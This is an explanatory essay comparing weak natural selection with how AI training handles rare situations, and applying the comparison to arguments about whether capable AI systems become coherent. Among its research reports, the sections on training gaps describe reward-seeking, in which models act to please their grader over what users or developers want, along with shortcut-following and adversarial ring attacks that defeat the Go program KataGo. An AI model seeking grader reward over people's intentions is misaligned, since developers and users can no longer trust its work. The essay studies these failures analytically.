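A one-in-a-million situation has a 37% chance of being missing from a million training examples, a 5% chance with three million and a 0.005% chance with ten million. If 100,000 different situations are each this rare, together they make up a tenth of everything the system will encounter. A million examples would leave out about 37,000 of them, so the trained system would face a situation missing from its training about 3.7% of the time.

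### An equation that training and selection share

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a more exact parallel for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. They treat every possible pair of request and answer as a member of a population. Let s be how strongly a pair shows some trait, such as flattery, and let ω be the pair's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If s stays the same for each pair, the average level of the trait changes by

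the covariance of ω and s,

which measures how far the pairs that gain probability are also the ones that show the trait. Biologists know this as the main term of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait.

Suppose a tenth of a model's answers flatter the user, and an update makes each flattering answer 9% more likely and every other answer 1% less likely. The covariance between flattery and the factor by which an answer's probability changes is 0.1 × 0.9 × (1.09 − 0.99) = 0.009, so the share of flattering answers rises from 10% to 10.9%. If no answer flatters the user, the covariance is zero and flattery can't spread, however much training would reward it.

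The derivation needs little more than the definition of an average, so the equation holds for almost any process that changes how common things are. The equation doesn't show that training and selection work by similar mechanisms. Biologists have also drawn the parallel. *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection* (McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues, 2026) treats selection as a learning algorithm and shows that the fitness a lineage loses while adapting limits how much information it gains.

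### Noise without a drift barrier

Each training step uses a random batch of examples, so the actual step differs from the average one. This noise resembles genetic drift, but it does much less damage to what a network has learned about rare situations.

Drift acts on a gene at full strength even when no individual uses it, but a parameter that matters only in one rare situation has a gradient of zero in every other situation. Other examples therefore add no noise to it, and it stays unchanged until the next relevant example. If the situation has a probability of one in a million, a billion examples provide about 1,000 corrections, and ten billion provide about 10,000. More generations don't help a population in the same way. When an advantage is well below 1/(4Ne), mutation and drift keep replacing the better variant, so the population is no more likely to have it after a billion generations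 than after a million.

Training has no such threshold. It usually adjusts a single set of parameters, so a correction can't be lost by chance, as a mutation can when its only carrier leaves no offspring. Even a tiny gradient has some effect, unless the computer rounds it to zero. Many training methods also take larger steps for parameters that seldom receive a gradient, which gives rare situations more influence than the formula above suggests.

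Most of a network's parameters affect its behavior in many situations, so updates for common situations can undo what it learned from a rare one. Rarely needed skills can therefore decay during training, though more through this interference than by chance.

### Words that models hardly ever saw

Language models provide a simple test of what happens to parts of a network that training barely uses. They read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers often build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another, so some tokens rarely appear in training. Many of these rare tokens come from computer code or website usernames, and they can make a model produce nonsense.

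Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched for under-trained tokens in the models of the time. They ranked each model's tokens by how little training their parameters seemed to have had, then tested the 2% that seemed least trained with repetitive prompts that lead a model to repeat almost any ordinary token. They counted a token as under-trained if the model still gave it a probability below 1%. Typically, between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary met this criterion.

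Land and Bartolo could compare their results with the actual training data for one model, OLMo. Their estimates of how little each token had been trained closely matched how often it appeared in that data. They then tested 49,575 of OLMo's tokens, and 191 failed. Of those, 175 were among the 993 that had looked least trained.

A comparison between models also suggests that the training data causes under-trained tokens. GPT-NeoX, whose developers built its vocabulary from its own training data, had 10 confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo used the same vocabulary with different training data and had 178. Pythia, which is closely related to GPT-NeoX but about the size of OLMo, had 14, so size doesn't explain the difference.

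The parameters for these tokens change in predictable ways. In many models, one set of parameters represents tokens that the model reads and another represents tokens that it may write. If a token never appears in training, its reading parameters change only through weight decay, a common technique that shrinks parameters slightly at every step. Its writing parameters keep changing, because the token is never the right answer and training keeps making it less likely. Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens partly by looking for this change, which such tokens share.

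Weight decay loosely resembles mutation, since both erode whatever examples or selection don't maintain. Suppose that a parameter matters only in a situation of probability p. Each time the situation comes up, training pulls the parameter towards its best value with a force of k times the remaining distance. At every step, weight decay pulls it towards zero with a force of λ times its size. The two balance when the parameter reaches a fraction

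pk / (pk + λ)

of its best value. With a k of 1 and a λ of 0.00001, that is 99% if the situation comes up once in 1,000 examples, 50% if it comes up once in 100,000, and 1% if it comes up once in ten million.

Like mutation–selection balance, weight decay sets a level of rarity below which a skill fades. But mutation is random and damages different individuals in different ways, whereas weight decay shrinks every parameter towards the same value. Developers can also turn it off.

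### When the model has to discover the right action

A language model first learns from existing text, where each example includes the right next token. The model can learn from a rare example even if it would never have produced that token itself. In reinforcement learning, the model has to try the right action before training can reward it. Reinforcement learning is therefore closer to natural selection, which can favour only variants that already exist.

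Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how rare an action can be before reinforcement learning misses it. They trained small language models on nine million text games with obstacles such as a locked chest. The chest's key normally works 80% of the time. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the player needs another tool, such as a hammer. If 5% of locks have changed, the chance that a lock is one of them after k failures of the key is

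0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k),

which is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The best policy is to try the key twice and then switch.

The researchers varied how often players in the original games switched after two failures, then trained the models with reinforcement learning. When players switched in one of every 23 such decisions, the models learned to switch in 21 of 30 training runs. They learned to switch in none of the 90 runs where the rate was one in 232 or lower. Training even cut the probability of switching by a quarter to a half, because the models kept earning rewards with the key.

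Models made their attempts in groups, and training compared each attempt with its group's average, so a model learned nothing from a group in which every attempt failed. When about 35 of a run's groups were expected to contain a successful switch, the model had an even chance of learning to switch. With 10 such groups the chance was about one in ten, and with 80 about nine in ten.

Luck largely decided whether a run learned a rare but useful action, much as it decides whether a new beneficial mutation spreads. But with four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that none had learned with the original amount. The researchers estimate that half of the runs would learn a switch ten times rarer if given about 40 times the original amount of training.

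The runs also differed from natural selection in how widely a lesson spread. The games tested nine pairs of obstacles and tools. The model learned to switch tools for none of the pairs in 138 of 210 runs, for all nine in 53, and for only some in 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its tendency to switch there rose by 93 percentage points.

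Shared parameters make this possible. A small training step on situation 1 changes the loss in situation 2 by about

−η × (gradient of L₁ · gradient of L₂),

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients parameter by parameter and adding up the results. If the same changes to the parameters help in both situations, practice in one improves behaviour in the other. If they conflict, practice in one makes the other worse. An unseen situation contributes nothing to training, but training can still change what a model does in it.

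The lesson spread so completely partly because all nine obstacles had the same structure. The models were tiny by current standards, with at most 85 million parameters, so the figure of 35 groups won't carry over to large models. The figure also changed with details of the training method, such as the step size.

### Go programs that amateurs can beat

Developers can make a rare situation common in training by adding more examples of it, which is called oversampling. Animals can't do this for their descendants, so it is one of the largest differences between training and selection. Oversampling works only if developers know which situations need it and the model applies what it learns to similar ones, and the game of Go shows that neither is guaranteed.

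KataGo is a Go program that learned mostly by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program purely to beat it, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The attacker played so badly otherwise that human amateurs could beat it.

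A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. Several other strong Go programs share this weakness, and humans have since beaten them in the same way.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attack soon stopped working. But Wang and colleagues retrained the attacker against the improved versions, as did Tseng, McLean and colleagues later in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table shows how often the ring attack won. KataGo plays better when it searches more positions before each move.

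| KataGo version | Attacker | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the extra practice | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, before the extra practice | Original | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |

Tseng and colleagues also found a different weakness in the December 2023 version. An attacker that tricked KataGo into giving away two stones won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, which is more than it needs to play at a superhuman level.

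Rarity alone doesn't explain these mistakes, because they persisted after plenty of practice. Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds in which it trained against an attacker and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo played attackers in 18% of its games, so rings were no longer rare. The final version reliably beat all the attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker trained with less than 5% as much computing power won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, again by capturing a ring.

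To a human, the new rings differed only slightly from the old ones and were no harder to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea of a ring. Rarity can explain why self-play left the weakness in place, but not why it survived so much practice. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a very different one, and the ring attack still worked. They suspect that the problem comes from self-play, which gives a program little incentive to explore blind spots that its only opponent shares.

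These tests cover KataGo only up to May 2024, so they don't settle whether it is still vulnerable in 2026. They do show that a rare mistake matters more when an opponent can exploit it. Like a cuckoo, the attacker makes its victim face a situation that used to be rare, and it does so in every game. But KataGo's parameters stayed fixed while each attacker trained, whereas a host bird population can evolve while cuckoos do.

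### Forecasting failures that tests don't find

Developers can't oversample a situation if they don't know it causes trouble, and ordinary testing may not reveal it. Suppose one request in ten million makes a model likely to give a dangerous answer. A test with 10,000 requests would include no such requests 99.9% of the time, but if the model later handles 100 million requests, it should receive about ten of them.

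*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to predict such failures from tests in which they don't occur. For each test request, researchers estimate the probability, however small, that the model will show the unwanted behaviour. They then measure how quickly requests become scarcer as that probability rises, and extend the pattern beyond the highest probability in the test.

In the experiments, extending the curve predicted how often requests would exceed a danger threshold that no test request had reached. The curve's shape mattered a great deal. The log-normal distribution, a common alternative, slightly underestimated the most extreme probabilities and so vastly underestimated the number of dangerous requests.

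*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes a similar approach, using a more efficient way to estimate the risk of each request. If r is the fraction of requests above the threshold, the chance of receiving at least one among n requests is

1 − (1 − r)^n.

This is one minus the chance of missing a rare situation in training, with r in place of p. A situation too rare to appear in training or testing can therefore be almost certain to appear once a model is widely used.

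Both methods assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. The Go attacks violated this assumption because the attackers searched for positions that hardly ever come up in normal play. A forecast based on ordinary requests could also be far too low if people are looking for weaknesses.

### What models do where training left gaps

In situations that training never covered, a model usually applies whatever rule worked in the situations that training did cover, much as an animal does when it meets something its ancestors never faced. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example in which researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the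 coin. Both rules earned the same reward during training, so training did not favour the intended one.

A model can also learn a useful shortcut even when training penalises the shortcut's failures. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on arithmetic questions with four possible answers, each with a hint that was sometimes wrong, and rewarded only correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time during training, the resulting models followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. A model that is bad at arithmetic earns more reward by following such hints than by guessing, even though it makes a mistake whenever the hint is wrong.

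More varied training covers some of the situations that were missing, but it may also change which kind of rule a model applies in those that are still missing. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments.

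Suppose training consists of a million attempts, split evenly among environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets 100,000 attempts' worth of practice if there are ten environments, but only 100 if there are 10,000. A strategy that works everywhere gets a million in both cases, so it can come to dominate even if the model rarely uses it at first.

One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will score highly and does that. At the other extreme, a model could memorise a good action for each environment. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, also found that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. With enough variety, reward-seeking could come to dominate even from a very low starting probability. Each tenfold fall in that probability multiplied the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

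Experiments on real models provide some evidence of reward-seeking, but they don't isolate the effect of variety. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions did what the grader rewarded more often.

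If the framework's prediction is right, a broadly trained model should make fewer arbitrary mistakes in unfamiliar situations than a narrowly trained one, because it will apply a general strategy. Its remaining mistakes should be more alike, and they could be more serious if the strategy is to please a grader. Under weak selection, by contrast, a rule that nothing maintains should decay differently in different populations.

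## What weak selection implies about the coherence of capable AI systems

People who argue that advanced AI could be dangerous often assume that a capable system will choose consistently, as though it gave every outcome a fixed value and pursued the highest. Eliezer Yudkowsky defended a version of this assumption in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article for the reference website Arbital. The article's example, adapted from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, is a money pump in which a traveller with circular preferences spends $150 on three taxi rides and ends up back at the start.

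Yudkowsky argues that any process strong and general enough to produce a very capable agent should eliminate such obvious waste. The process could be training, corrections by programmers or the agent's own attempts to do better. He claims only that the agent would appear consistent to people, because perfect consistency would take too much computation. If people can foresee a damaging inconsistency, a highly capable agent should be able to find and remove it.

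The article allows for exceptions. Training might make an agent capable without removing one kind of inconsistency, as long as the agent also tolerates it. Other inconsistencies might do no damage, so removing them wouldn't be worth even a little computation. Weak selection suggests looking for both in situations that training rarely includes and in choices where a mistake does almost no harm.

### Two opposite uses of the same argument

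Humans seem to be a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim, since they are very capable and still inconsistent. The AI researcher Katja Grace notes in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that whatever pressure towards coherence exists has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. But if selection on the decisions that people get wrong was very weak, their mistakes are weak evidence about what strong optimisation would do.

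But the same reasoning suggests that AI systems will keep making mistakes in situations where training gave little or no penalty for them. Anyone who uses weak selection to excuse human inconsistency therefore has to explain what else would correct an AI system in those situations.

Weak selection doesn't explain every failure. The Go program KataGo kept losing to ring attacks after plenty of practice against them, and starlings learned to give up food even though they got feedback on every choice. Calling an agent insufficiently optimised whenever it makes a mistake would also make Yudkowsky's claim impossible to test.

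### What coherence theorems prove

Supporters of the claim often cite mathematical theorems as evidence. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) examined these theorems and found that none proves the claim. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent's choices fit expected-utility maximisation exactly when its preferences meet four conditions. The theorem doesn't link these conditions to losing money. Money-pump arguments do, but they need further assumptions.

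Thornley focuses on completeness, the condition that an agent must either prefer one of two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may have no preference. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, but they may still have no preference, which would violate completeness.

Such a person could swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. Under this policy, the person refuses the egg alone because they have already given up the egg and the dollar. The policy never requires the person to act against a preference, as long as their preferences don't run in a circle and they can foresee the offers. A follow-up post, *Let's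 look for coherence theorems*, states the disputed claim more precisely and proves that it is false in general.

Incomplete preferences could survive strong optimisation because they need not cause any loss. The same reasoning doesn't apply to circular preferences. The policy depends on remembering earlier offers, so a language model that forgets each conversation couldn't apply it across conversations.

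Grace also discusses the AI researcher Rohin Shah's objection that any behaviour maximises some measure of value. For example, a creature that lies on the ground twitching maximises a measure that gives one point for exactly those twitches and nothing for anything else. If every behaviour counts as coherent, knowing that a system is coherent doesn't help predict what it will do.

Grace replies that an agent's behaviour has to fit the preferences it actually has. Suppose a software assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a more limited membership than the original $5 one. If the assistant wants a good membership and a low price, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could invent a goal that these choices serve. Grace concludes that the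 pressure towards coherence is real but that nobody knows how strong it is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion.

### Whether an agent can repair itself

Natural selection can act against a mistake only after some animals have had fewer offspring because of it. An agent that can reason might find the same mistake by imagining a situation in which it would occur, even if that situation never arises.

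An AI system could remove circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, without checking every case. Among 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs and about 20.7 million sets of three, and any set of three could form a circle. But if the system gives each outcome a number and always chooses the one with the higher number, no circle is possible. The best reason to expect AI systems to be more coherent than animals is that this single repair would cover rare and common choices alike.

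In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, the AI researcher David Krueger questions the idea that intelligent systems tend to become more rational as they improve. A system trained to classify examples could get a perfect score by changing the test so that every example belonged to the same class, but such systems don't seem to try this. He suspects that imperfect agents will sometimes make themselves more rational but may be unable to get past certain limits, just as repeatedly adding one never reaches infinity.

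A reply to the post describes a hypothetical agent programmed to be certain that 51 is prime. No evidence could change its mind, even though 51 is 3 × 17. But if it built a successor, it would have no reason to program in the same certainty, so the successor could discover the error. An agent that cannot correct its own mistake may therefore still avoid passing it on.

Some critics doubt that a capable agent would want a single ranking. They think training produces many tendencies, each strongest in the contexts that reinforced it, much as evolution gave animals fear, play and friendship instead of one overriding desire for offspring. Such an agent might stop wasting money but keep its conflicting tendencies, as a person might refuse a pill that would make them a perfect maximiser. It could still build a more coherent successor.

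An agent corrects its own mistakes only if training has taught it to check its choices, and it may check those choices with the same faulty judgement that produced them.

### Exploiters, wide use and simple rules

Even if an agent doesn't look for its own mistakes, others may. Like cuckoos and the Go attackers, someone who profits from a rare mistake can make it common, which gives the agent or its developers a reason to correct it. This works only for mistakes that somebody can exploit and, as with KataGo, the correction may not cover every form of the mistake.

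Rare mistakes also add up when many people use the same AI system. Suppose a mistake costs a user $1 and occurs once in ten million requests. A person who makes 10,000 requests a year loses a tenth of a cent a year on average. If the system handles a billion requests a day, its users lose $100 a day in total, or $36,500 a year, so a repair that costs $10,000 is worth making. An animal species has no developer who can add up the losses of all its members and correct every member at once.

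A developer has to notice an inconsistency before correcting it, and inconsistencies are harder to notice than ordinary errors. Each choice in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) can look reasonable on its own. If three users each see a different one of these choices, none of them sees a contradiction.

A system could also be coherent for reasons unrelated to penalties. If it scores each option separately and picks the highest score, its preferences can't be circular, even in situations absent from training. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a language model that has to answer with a single token does something similar. Its chance of choosing an option rises with the option's score, by the same formula that applies to the simulated gamblers that evolved a taste for risk and that economists use to describe consumers. But the scores can depend on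 how the question presents the options. The models were coherent about the economic content of their choices, but irrelevant features of the menu also influenced them. If an option's score changes with the alternatives beside it, preferences can again be circular.

### Measuring the preferences of language models

The best-known evidence that AI systems become more coherent as they improve comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. More capable models were more consistent. In the largest, preferences were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce.

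The test was fairly easy, because outcomes picked from such a varied list often differ greatly in value. Even a rate of 1% would mean about 207,000 circles among the 20.7 million possible sets of three.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) gave models a harder test. They turned each of 100 outcomes into a ladder of seven versions, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one when the alternative is the same. On average, models passed this test for only 59.5% of the combinations of ladder and alternative.

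| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The mid-sized model was the most consistent of the three, so consistency did not rise steadily with scale. Reasoning before answering helped all three, which is some evidence for self-correction, but it helped least on the topics where models were most inconsistent. For GPT-5.4, reasoning raised the pass rate from 56% to 90% on questions about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion.

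The test is strict, because a single reversal anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. If reversals were independent, a reversal at about 8% of the steps would produce the average pass rate. When models compared the versions directly, they put them in the right order 97% of the time. The results show that inconsistency is common, but they don't contradict the finding that most choices fit a broad ranking.

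Some of the inconsistency may come from models following several rankings instead of one. Suppose a model uses the ranking A > B > C a third of the time, B > C > A another third, and C > A > B the rest. It then chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, although every ranking is consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports that a mixture of rankings often predicted models' choices better than a single ranking with random errors. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, one model chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete.

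Chawla and colleagues suggest that such mixtures arise because models learn from millions of writers with conflicting values. Ajayi and colleagues similarly attribute the poor results on religion to disagreement in the training text. Religion is a common topic, so under both explanations, a model can be inconsistent even about subjects that training covered thoroughly.

Models are also inconsistent about everyday purchases. Suppose a model would pay up to $300 for one flight and $360 for another, and both have the same price. It should then say that the second flight's price would have to rise by $60 to make the two equally attractive. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found large mismatches of this kind in six models' valuations of flights, apartments and hotels.

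### Preferences that change with the task

A consistent ranking is less informative if it holds only for one type of question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the same choices both with no particular task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of outcomes stayed much the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another typically shifted by a factor of about 2.5. For example, a model that valued one life in one country as much as ten in another might value it as much as 25, or only four, when writing something else.

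Models' stated preferences may also have little influence on what they do, even when those preferences are consistent. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings of outcomes to seven models' choices, and the rankings correctly predicted 94% of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays and other texts, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. Texts written for high-ranked outcomes beat texts written for low-ranked ones 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better text 77% of the time.

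### Inconsistent errors in long tasks

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models make the same mistake each time or a different one. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a system's error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. One measure of incoherence is variance divided by total error, which is bias² plus variance. If bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, incoherence is 75%. Averaging three independent attempts cuts variance to 0.1 and incoherence to 50%.

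Researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer models reasoned or the more actions they took, the less consistent their errors were. This was true even when comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. In one family of models, larger versions made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest.

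Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They add that consistent errors could still dominate if training rewards the wrong thing, though they believe this did not happen in their tasks. Their measure also differs from coherence in decision theory, because a model that made the same circular choices every time would have no variance and so would count as coherent by their measure but not in decision theory.

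### Common and rare decisions

None of these studies compares common decisions with rare ones that are otherwise similar, so none directly tests whether weak training pressure causes inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues separated easy questions from hard ones, but a question's difficulty doesn't determine how common it is.

Chawla and colleagues came a little closer to testing the effect of rarity by asking seven models which of two cities had more people and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. City populations are the more familiar subject. Three models seemed to use more rankings for half-lives, although one of those estimates was unreliable. Two used more for cities, and two used one ranking for each subject. The half-life questions were also harder, so even a clear difference wouldn't have shown that rarity caused it.

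If models value a situation for what it is likely to lead to, the value they place on it should be close to the expected value of its outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' choices came close to this pattern when the probabilities were realistic, but not when they were unrealistic. The models may have been less coherent about unfamiliar situations, or they may have ignored implausible numbers and relied on what they knew about the world.

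Studies of grammar separate common cases from rare ones more cleanly. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested whether seven models gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. When very rare words replaced common ones, accuracy fell from about 76–79% by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. A general rule learned from common words evidently covers most rare ones.

A language model can follow a pattern with familiar words but fail to extend it to invented ones. English speakers avoid putting adjectives such as "asleep" before a noun, as in "the asleep child". In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 put familiar adjectives of this type before the noun 22.5% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary adjectives. When the adjectives were invented, it did so 75% of the time for the "asleep" type and 65% for the ordinary type, so the avoidance had disappeared.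 Nobody has run an equally clean comparison for choices between outcomes.
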